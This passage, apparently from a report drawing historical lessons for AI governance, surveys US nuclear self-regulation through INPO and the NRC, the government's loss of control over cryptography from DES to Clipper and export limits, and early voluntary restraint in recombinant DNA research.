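The cap made a private market possible, but it also reduced owners' financial incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Congress partly corrected this in 1975. After a serious accident at any reactor in the country, every owner could be required to pay up to $5 million for each of its own reactors. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor, and in 2024 Congress renewed the scheme for 40 years.

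### Why Congress split the regulator in 1974

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Its leaders wanted the industry to grow, but a strict safety ruling could delay a plant they had encouraged a utility to build.

This became hard to defend in the early 1970s, when the AEC held long hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting if its normal cooling fails. Critics used the hearings to show that some of the AEC's own experts doubted the systems would work as planned.

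In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation, and an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over weapons and the promotion of nuclear power. Some supporters of the split wanted a tougher regulator, while others hoped after the oil crisis that an agency devoted to licensing would approve plants faster.

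The split removed the official conflict of interest but not the industry's influence. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) takes its title from a 1987 complaint by an NRC official that the agency had given in to pressure and left the industry to regulate itself. POGO chose its examples to support its campaign against the NRC, but this complaint came from inside the agency.

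### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but public trust collapsed. A presidential commission told the industry that it had to set and enforce its own standards, not just obey government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they fund and whose board they fill.

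In 2010 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and that INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more reviewing their findings.

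INPO then gave each site a grade:

| Grade | Share of sites around 2010 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations at an industry dinner, and lower insurance premiums |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | No special action |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | More attention and help from INPO; at grade 4, the chief executive must explain the problems to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shuts down |

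Once a year, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. A chief executive with a poor grade usually described his plan for improvement, and other chief executives could lend him staff. One executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

Insurers also gave utilities a financial reason to earn good grades and stay in INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual like the one Trout wants for AI developers, covers damage to the plants themselves. It could see INPO's grades but not copy them, and it charged less to insure plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show that it had equally good oversight or risk losing its cover, and none ever left.

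The NRC stayed in the background. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also ran its own inspections and, unlike INPO, had the legal power to close a plant.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO needed the NRC's power to shut plants down. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and held meetings, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. INPO then convened an industry panel that condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had been too weak by itself, but it probably went further in removing bad managers than the NRC would have.

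Self-policing without a strong regulator has a worse record. The National Commission cites a voluntary American programme, begun in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the agency responsible ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The commission also thought it mattered that INPO does not lobby. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, both writes drilling standards and lobbies for oil companies. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had fallen so low that almost any company could meet them.

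### Hostages of each other

Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that utilities paid for inspectors who could embarrass them because, after Three Mile Island, an accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against every utility. The NRC gives much the same explanation.

The risk of losing money from an accident at another company's plant does not by itself make a company careful. Suppose there are *n* utilities, an accident at any plant costs each of them *L*, and a precaution costing *c* lowers the chance of an accident by *d*. The precaution reduces the expected losses of the utility that takes it by *dL*, so that utility will pay for it only if *c* < *dL*. The industry's expected losses fall by *ndL*, so utilities will forgo some precautions that would save the industry more than they cost.

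If an accident at one utility would cost each of 26 utilities $1 billion, a precaution that cuts the probability of the accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 million to each and $26 million to all of them together. A utility that considered only its own gain would not spend $10 million on the precaution, even though the other 25 would gain $25 million. Each utility therefore has a reason to watch the others, and INPO gave them a way to do it.

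The writer Devanney puts more weight on insurance, arguing that Three Mile Island made utilities realise that the Price-Anderson Act had turned them into each other's insurers. This probably mattered less than he suggests, because utilities could then be charged at most $5 million per reactor. The larger danger to them was that regulators or voters would close plants that had cost hundreds of millions to build.

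Unlike companies in most industries, most utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping another utility fix its plant. In the AI race model, their enmity *e* was close to zero.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors performed much better in the decades after Three Mile Island. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years before the article. By INPO's own figures, a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010, while workers' radiation exposure fell by about a factor of six.

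The improvement can't all be credited to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no plants outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and from the late 1990s competition in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep reactors running. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits stricter enforcement and protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. It says a Republican Congress attacked that enforcement in the 1990s.

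Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner can increase it by ignoring faults as well as by maintaining the reactor well. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

INPO most likely contributed to the improvements, since they cover several different measures and INPO changed a company's management in the Peach Bottom case. It is impossible to say how much of the total improvement INPO caused.

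### The price of confidentiality

INPO argues that plant workers speak more openly when its reports are private. It used to send each report to the whole industry, then decided to give it only to the utility concerned. It still shares useful lessons with other plants but removes the name of the site.

People who live near a plant can't find out its grade. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued the NRC in the 1980s for INPO reports that the agency held. An appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

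In the mid-1980s a panel of senior industry executives recommended publicly naming the best plants and those that needed special attention, but the utilities rejected the idea. A compromise would be to name a plant only if its poor grade lasted. This would protect honest discussion of new problems while ensuring that persistent ones eventually became public.

INPO's inspectors have excellent access to plants and don't work for the utility they inspect. But they lack an important part of research independence because they can't freely publish their findings or warn the public. INPO served the utilities and the NRC well but gave independent researchers very little.

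### The 2025 order to speed up licensing

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says the order also sets an 18-month limit for decisions on building and running new reactors. The agency must now balance safety against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security. This restores some of the AEC's interest in promoting nuclear power, which Congress had tried to remove from the regulator in 1974. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said the president had given no cause.

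The NRC moved quickly. By May 2026 it had completed five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). It had also given TerraPower a permit to build a new type of reactor and renewed an existing plant's licence in under 12 months.

Some changes affect the safety standard itself. Operators have long had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", not just below a legal limit. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that in March the NRC removed this phrase from its new licensing rules for advanced reactors. The agency said its general radiation rules were sufficient.

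The largest proposal, at 553 pages, came in July. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That schedule would miss the president's 23 November deadline.

Outsiders can still challenge a licence at a hearing, but new NRC rules published on 3 November set strict deadlines and usually an 18-month schedule for the most complex cases. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers. That restriction would have hurt small local groups most.

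Losing staff may be a bigger danger than any single rule. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC was losing people unusually fast and that the White House wanted to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "very senior, most experienced" staff were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them. The NRC says it will still review every application independently.

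INPO still inspects plants and now also monitors their operating data between visits, as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes. It can find a problem even if the NRC has fewer experts. But if a utility ignores INPO's warning, as Peach Bottom's owner did, only the NRC can order it to shut down the reactor.

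## Why did governments lose control of cryptography?

After 1946 the American government could control nuclear research partly because it owned the uranium and plutonium, but codes need no scarce material. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Governments encrypt their own messages and try to read other people's, so for decades intelligence agencies employed most of the experts in cryptography, the study of making such codes.

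In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) had lost control of cryptography research by about 1980, but it limited what American companies could sell abroad until 2000.

### The argument over 56 bits

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, asked companies for an encryption method that government offices and businesses could share. IBM supplied one and the NSA helped revise it. It became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks soon relied on it.

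A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress ordered, gives IBM's original key as 128 bits and the final one as 56. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on a declassified NSA history, describes part of the bargaining, in which the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and the two sides settled on 56. That left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 256 times fewer than a 64-bit key would have given.

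Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University argued that a rich government could build a machine to try every DES key. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it. The agency's own history makes that denial misleading at best. But the National Research Council found that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened DES against a kind of attack few outsiders knew about. The agency apparently wanted a code that would stop a business rival but not a government with a serious codebreaking effort, and Inman has since described its aim in similar terms.

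The critics were right that DES keys were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

### The letter and the secrecy orders

Two people who wanted to use a code once had to exchange a key beforehand, often by courier. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published a way to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap:

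1. Alice and Bob openly choose a prime number *p* and another number *g*.
2. Alice picks a secret number *a* and sends Bob the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*.
3. Bob picks a secret number *b* and sends Alice the remainder when *g*^*b* is divided by *p*.
4. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and takes the remainder again. Both get the same result, which becomes the key.

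With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 2 and *b* = 7, Alice sends 2, Bob sends 17, and both arrive at 13. An eavesdropper would have to work out *a* or *b* from the numbers sent. That takes seconds here, but it is impractical when *p* has hundreds of digits.

The NSA regarded this technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found it without using secret material. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published their work, that such papers might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

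Hellman and two students were due to present new work at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but added that if a court disagreed, the university could not go to jail for Hellman. Hellman gave the students' talks because Stanford could defend an employee more easily, and the students stood on stage with him. Nobody prosecuted them. Suppressing the subject was probably hopeless by then. Researchers at MIT had offered a report on RSA, another method that needs no courier, to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

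Officials also used patent law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the case of George Davida, whose employer, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on his encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to disclose the device's principles only to federal agents, or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them within the year.

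### How voluntary review worked

Inman first wanted a law that would let the government restrict cryptographic research, much as the Atomic Energy Act restricted nuclear research. Congress and the Carter administration were trying to loosen the Pentagon's hold on trade, so the bill made no progress. He turned instead to pre-publication review, in which researchers submit their work to an authority for security screening before publishing it.

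A nine-member group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer designed the scheme, which took effect in 1981. The NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return them promptly and explain any proposed cuts or delays as fully as it could. An author who objected could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to follow the advice.

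Davida cast the only vote against the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

Compliance seems to have been good at first. By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had handled about 46 papers, from a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It saw a security problem in only two and settled both with the authors.

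The scheme placed little burden on researchers, but it also gave the government little protection. MIT, for example, sent its cryptography papers to the NSA on the same day it sent them to other experts for comment. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get past it. Fission physicists had held papers back in 1940 because of the war, but cryptographers in 1981 had no such reason to do so. Hellman thought that colleagues barred from publishing would give a hundred talks instead.

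The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that research had not suffered in the long run. Inman recalls that it "fell apart" after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Both may be right, since a voluntary scheme can formally remain in effect after most people have forgotten it. Wallerstein had noticed that it suited a field of a few dozen specialists, most of whom knew each other. It could not restrain companies that wrote encryption software and never submitted papers.

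Controlling research funding might have worked better. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over funding unclassified cryptography from the National Science Foundation, which would have let it screen every proposal. Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, had applied to the foundation and feared that the NSA would classify his work. The White House decided that both agencies should keep funding research, so cryptographers could still get grants from an agency that did not break codes.

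### A telephone with a key for the government

By the 1990s, officials worried more about products than papers. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would buy it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to use a new chip from the NSA instead. The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. It worked like this:

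1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and stored one at NIST and the other at the Treasury. Neither part was any use alone.
2. When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a temporary 80-bit key for that conversation.
3. Each chip locked a copy of the temporary key with its permanent key. It sent this copy down the line with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting errors. A further layer of encryption covered the whole package.
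4. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt anything until it had received a package with a valid checksum.
5. Police with legal authority to tap the line recorded the call and the package. The FBI opened the outer layer and read the serial number.
6. NIST and the Treasury supplied their parts of the permanent key. Together these unlocked the temporary key, and so the conversation.

This arrangement, known as key escrow, was supposed to protect people from everyone except a government with a lawful warrant. A panel convened by the computing society ACM (1994) pointed out weaknesses in the legal protection. Once the FBI had a chip's permanent key, it could decrypt every call made with that chip until somebody erased the key, which at first had to be done by hand. Under the Justice Department's procedures, a suspect could not get evidence thrown out on the grounds that officials had broken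 the escrow rules.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a technical flaw. As he recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the receiving chip could not check whether a package contained the right key, because it did not have the sender's permanent key. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random packages to their own chip until it accepted one. The other person's chip would accept it too, and the two could then use the NSA's strong encryption without the police being able to recover the key.

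NIST replied for the government in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not endanger users' privacy and hardly mattered for telephones. Blaze himself had written that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a call. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to use a different device or encrypt the call twice. This answered Blaze fairly, but it damaged the case for Clipper because it meant that a careful criminal could escape the system without being an expert.

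Blaze had unusual independence for someone whose employer sold the product. The NSA gave him a sample device and agreed he could publish, and his managers at Bell Laboratories defended him when executives elsewhere in AT&T complained.

He thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. The devices cost more than $1,000 each, while software could encrypt messages for almost nothing. Buyers had to trust a secret NSA method and a government database that would attract foreign spies. Almost all the written comments NIST received opposed the standard, but the government adopted it anyway in February 1994. Only AT&T ever built a full product around it, and the government had promised to buy a large number of the devices.

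The escrow plan was more reasonable than its failure suggests. *Privacy on the Line* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) describes it as an attempt to spread escrow everywhere through the government's purchasing power and influence over standards. If enough people had bought the chips, Congress might have banned the alternatives.

### Export limits, and a program as speech

Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States. But the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The National Research Council explains that products with 40-bit keys usually qualified for the Commerce Department's easier rules. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used 250 ordinary workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

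The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, because many companies did not want to write and support two versions of a product. The NSA therefore got some of what it wanted at home without asking Congress for a domestic ban.

The rules became absurd when officials applied them to information. In 1994 they let anyone export a textbook containing complete encryption programs but required a licence to export the same programs on a disk. Supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, later printed its code as a book, shipped the book to Europe and scanned the code back into a computer.

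Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics student, challenged the rules in court. In 1992 the State Department had told him that he needed an arms licence to publish Snuffle, a short program he had written. He sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal judge ruled first that computer code was speech, and then that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one.

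The full appeals court withdrew that judgment so it could rehear the case, and the government then changed its rules. A judge dismissed the case in 2003, after officials said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The case put pressure on the government but left no binding decision from the appeals court, much as the case over *The Progressive* had left the law on nuclear secrets unsettled.

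The National Research Council's report came out in May 1996, between Bernstein's first victory and the first big change in policy. It carried weight because Congress had asked for it. Gilmore (1996) circulated its recommendations the next day in *NRC Cryptography Report*. They called for no limits on encryption inside the United States, a policy made in public and closer alignment with the market. The committee wanted export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated." Tech Monitor reported that it feared foreign suppliers would meet the demand that American companies could not. The committee also opposed a hasty push for key escrow, though it supported pilot projects. In return, it offered the police more research money and penalties for using encryption to commit crimes, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

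The Clinton administration gave way over the next four years:

| | What American companies could export |
|---|---|
| **Before the change** | Usually 40-bit keys; most stronger products needed an arms licence |
| **From the end of 1996** | 56-bit keys for two years, if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| **From the end of 1998** | 56-bit keys without that promise, and stronger ones for banks and some other buyers |
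| **From January 2000** | Mass-market products with any key length, after one technical review, except to embargoed countries |

The 2000 rules also let people post encryption code online if they notified the government.

### What decided the outcome

Researchers and companies were mostly on the same side against the government, because researchers wanted to publish work on strong encryption and companies wanted to sell it. AT&T's decision to adopt Clipper shows that a large government purchase could break this alliance. Officials were divided too. In 1987 Congress had put NIST, part of a department that promotes business, in charge of civilian standards, partly because banks objected when the NSA planned to stop endorsing DES products.

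Strong encryption software was easy to copy, and a competent programmer abroad could write it from a published paper. Each year of export limits therefore cost American companies more sales and did less to keep strong encryption from foreign buyers. By contrast, a country under export controls cannot easily build its own advanced AI chips.

But by 1980 the ideas were already public, researchers had defied the NSA, and other countries had good mathematicians, yet the export limits lasted another twenty years. Online commerce best explains why the limits fell when they did. Inman remembers that in the 1970s hardly anyone except governments and drug dealers bought encryption, so restricting it annoyed few voters or investors. By the late 1990s every online shop needed it to protect credit card numbers. Researchers had little help in winning the freedom to publish, but strong encryption reached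 ordinary people only when a large industry needed it.

### What the government lost

The NSA had serious reasons for secrecy. According to Wallerstein, it feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn something that endangered American codes, which were slow to replace. In 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing machines to last until 2030.

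Inman now thinks the damage was smaller than he expected, because foreign buyers took up the new methods slowly. He says that today he would worry more about how quickly companies could protect themselves, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. His opinion matters because he had argued the other side. But outsiders can't check his assessment of the damage, since agencies rarely reveal which messages they failed to read.

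The police case for controlling encryption was weak in the 1990s and has become stronger. In 1994 the FBI's director told Congress about 91 recent court orders for surveillance that officers could not fully carry out. According to ACM's breakdown, 59 of them were hindered by mobile phones or features such as call forwarding. Blaze found that in 2010 American investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He explained that they could usually get the message from the sender's or recipient's computer. Since then, popular messaging apps have begun to encrypt conversations automatically so that even the companies running the apps can't read them. By 2019 the courts' annual report listed several hundred wiretaps with encryption, and officers failed to decipher most of them.

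The settlement of 2000 still came close to giving all three groups enough of what they wanted. Researchers could publish their work, and companies could sell encryption products abroad. The NSA could review products' technical details before export, and American rules no longer drove customers to foreign suppliers. Police forces have the best reason to disagree, because they lost a power they had relied on and got little in exchange.

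### The bill arrives in 2015

In the 1990s, companies built weak "export-grade" encryption into browsers and web servers so that they could sell them abroad. Many servers still supported it long after the law changed.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the connection could secretly ask a server for its old export-grade RSA key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. The key was only 512 bits long. RSA keys need to be much longer than DES keys for the same protection, and an attacker could break this one in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the secure websites they scanned were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site.

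Logjam, announced that May, did the same to Diffie and Hellman's method. The attacker forced both sides to use a 512-bit prime *p*. Most of the work of finding the secret numbers depends only on *p*, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. The NSA had wanted weak keys so that it could read foreign messages, but fifteen years later those keys left Americans open to attack by competent criminals.

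### An export rule that caught the defenders

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict tools for building and operating "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But researchers who find security flaws use similar tools and knowledge, and often have to explain an attack to a foreign company before it can fix its product.

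When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software in May 2015, researchers and technology companies protested that they might need a licence to report a flaw. The department withdrew the draft, and the American government went back to the other members to renegotiate the controls. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. The American version did not take effect until 2022.

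Researchers and companies were again on the same side, but this time they changed the rule without defeating its purpose. Members could still control spyware sales, and researchers could send bug reports abroad. The change took four years mostly because the rule's drafters hadn't gotten enough advice from the people who did the work.

### The dispute in 2026

Governments no longer try to keep strong encryption from the public, but they still disagree with technology companies over access to encrypted data. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to order Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case when someone else unlocked it. American courts have never settled whether the government can force a company to give this kind of help, and no federal law requires companies to keep a decryption key for the police.

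In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers rather than build a way in. In August American officials said Britain had backed down, but the press soon reported a second order limited to British users. The European Commission planned a "technology roadmap" for 2026 to look for ways of giving police access without weakening everyone's security. Cryptographers have looked for such a method since Clipper and generally doubt that one exists.

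Critics of building government access into encryption mainly object that spies could use it too. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into major telephone companies and had reportedly reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials advised people at risk to use encrypted messaging apps.

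## How did genetic engineering turn voluntary restraint into rules?

In 1974 molecular biologists asked competitors around the world to stop some dangerous experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everybody did. Physicists had failed to achieve similar restraint in 1939. By 1976 the American government had turned the biologists' restraint into rules, but it enforced them through research grants, so they did not bind private companies.

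### The experiments that biologists stopped

Genes are stretches of DNA, and most of them tell a cell how to make a particular protein. In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford showed how to move genes between species:

1. An enzyme cuts a gene out of one organism's DNA.
2. The same enzyme opens a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy.
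3. The researcher joins the two. The result is called recombinant DNA.
4. A bacterium takes in the plasmid, copies it whenever the cell divides, and may start making the protein.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria. Most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread harmful genes. Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course in June 1971, and that Robert Pollack, an instructor there, rang Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment.

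Boyer and Cohen's technique made such work much easier. Other biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and Berg chaired its committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that it was acting on possible rather than proven dangers. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to have guidelines written, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

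The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the moratorium was "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. Johnson, a research executive at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled that his organisation stopped work too.

Szilard was a refugee with little influence when he asked physicists to keep quiet. The eleven signers of the 1974 letter included Boyer and Cohen, who had much to gain from continuing. The signers asked for a delay in part of the field rather than silence about all of it, and unlike most proposals for pacing AI, theirs included a planned meeting to reconsider the delay. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and companies had hardly any money at stake yet.

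### Matching precautions to danger at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg's committee invited 150 people, including 60 from outside the United States. Sixteen were reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended, and a few were lawyers. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists from universities and government. Specialists in infectious disease, who knew more about how germs spread, gained more influence over the rules later.

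The organisers limited the agenda to accidents. They left out biological weapons, which a recent international convention had banned, and the ethics of altering human genes.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk:

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
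|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| **Low** | Joining harmless DNA from species that don't normally swap genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| **Moderate** | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside a laboratory |
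| **High** | Work that could make an organism severely dangerous | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The weakened bacteria made safety depend less on people being careful. Because they couldn't survive outside the laboratory, they would be much less dangerous if some escaped because a tired student forgot to close a cabinet. Berg and colleagues thought such organisms could make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude".

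The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference wanted biologists to keep deferring some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

### Rules backed by grants

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules on the day the conference ended. On 23 June 1976, NIH replaced them with its own stricter guidelines and planned to send copies to about 25,000 grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

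NIH could withdraw a researcher's funding for breaking the guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines at first applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to make the researchers they funded follow them too. But the agencies couldn't use this penalty against companies that had no federal grants.

Where NIH could withhold grants, it had real power but used it clumsily. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without proper approval. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had called the dangers imaginary, did nothing unsafe, but a missing agreement held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months.

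NIH also had the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, part of a 1981 report to Congress, points out that NIH saw its mission as promoting research. NIH's director had said publicly in 1980 that the agency must avoid becoming a regulator.

### The race to make human insulin

In the 1970s people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Biologists hoped that bacteria with the right gene could make human insulin. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and William Rutter and Howard Goodman's group at UCSF were trying to do this. So was Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in 1976.

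In *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, Stern (1995) explains that the three groups wanted different things. The university scientists preferred to copy a natural gene because it could teach them how cells control their genes. Genentech wanted a product, so it paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre to build artificial DNA that encoded the same protein.

According to Stern, the NIH guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA. Because Genentech chose synthetic DNA, it needed only minimal precautions and could work in a leased warehouse. Anyone who copied natural human DNA needed the highest level of containment, which hardly any laboratory had except those built for biological warfare research.

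The UCSF group got into trouble even with rat genes. In January 1977 NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the director still had to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard about the approval by telephone and started using the plasmid. By Cook-Deegan's account, he learned at a meeting on 4 February that it had not been certified. On 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene, and on 19 March he destroyed the bacteria.

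Ullrich repeated the work with another plasmid after NIH certified it in April. His superiors announced the success at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt, which *Science* revealed in September. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments.

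The breach seems to have begun as an honest mistake, which a colleague of Ullrich's also made. NIH's office for recombinant DNA was badly understaffed, and laboratories in a hurry often relied on telephone calls. The plasmid turned out to be safer than its replacement, so the rule made this experiment slightly riskier. NIH took no further action. But a federal judge in a later patent case found facts that the original investigations had missed, and competition had given the group a reason not to volunteer them.

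To work with the human gene, both university teams had to leave the country. Gilbert's went to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, for a month. Ullrich went to an Eli Lilly facility in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. Both teams accidentally contaminated their material while travelling or preparing to travel. Genentech's team produced human insulin on 24 August 1978, and Lilly was selling it by 1983.

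Genentech won partly because of the guidelines, but also because it concentrated on one goal, while the universities had students to train and broader questions to answer. It had also practised on a simpler hormone. Stern notes that Genentech paid for that experiment after NIH refused to fund it. Even without the contamination, Gilbert's team might only have tied. Still, the guidelines slowed the researchers who depended on public money and hardly affected the company closest to selling a product.

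### Why companies obeyed rules that didn't bind them

In early 1977 most people expected Congress to extend the guidelines to industry. A committee of federal agencies had just concluded that existing laws could not cover all recombinant DNA research. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over several years, but none became law.

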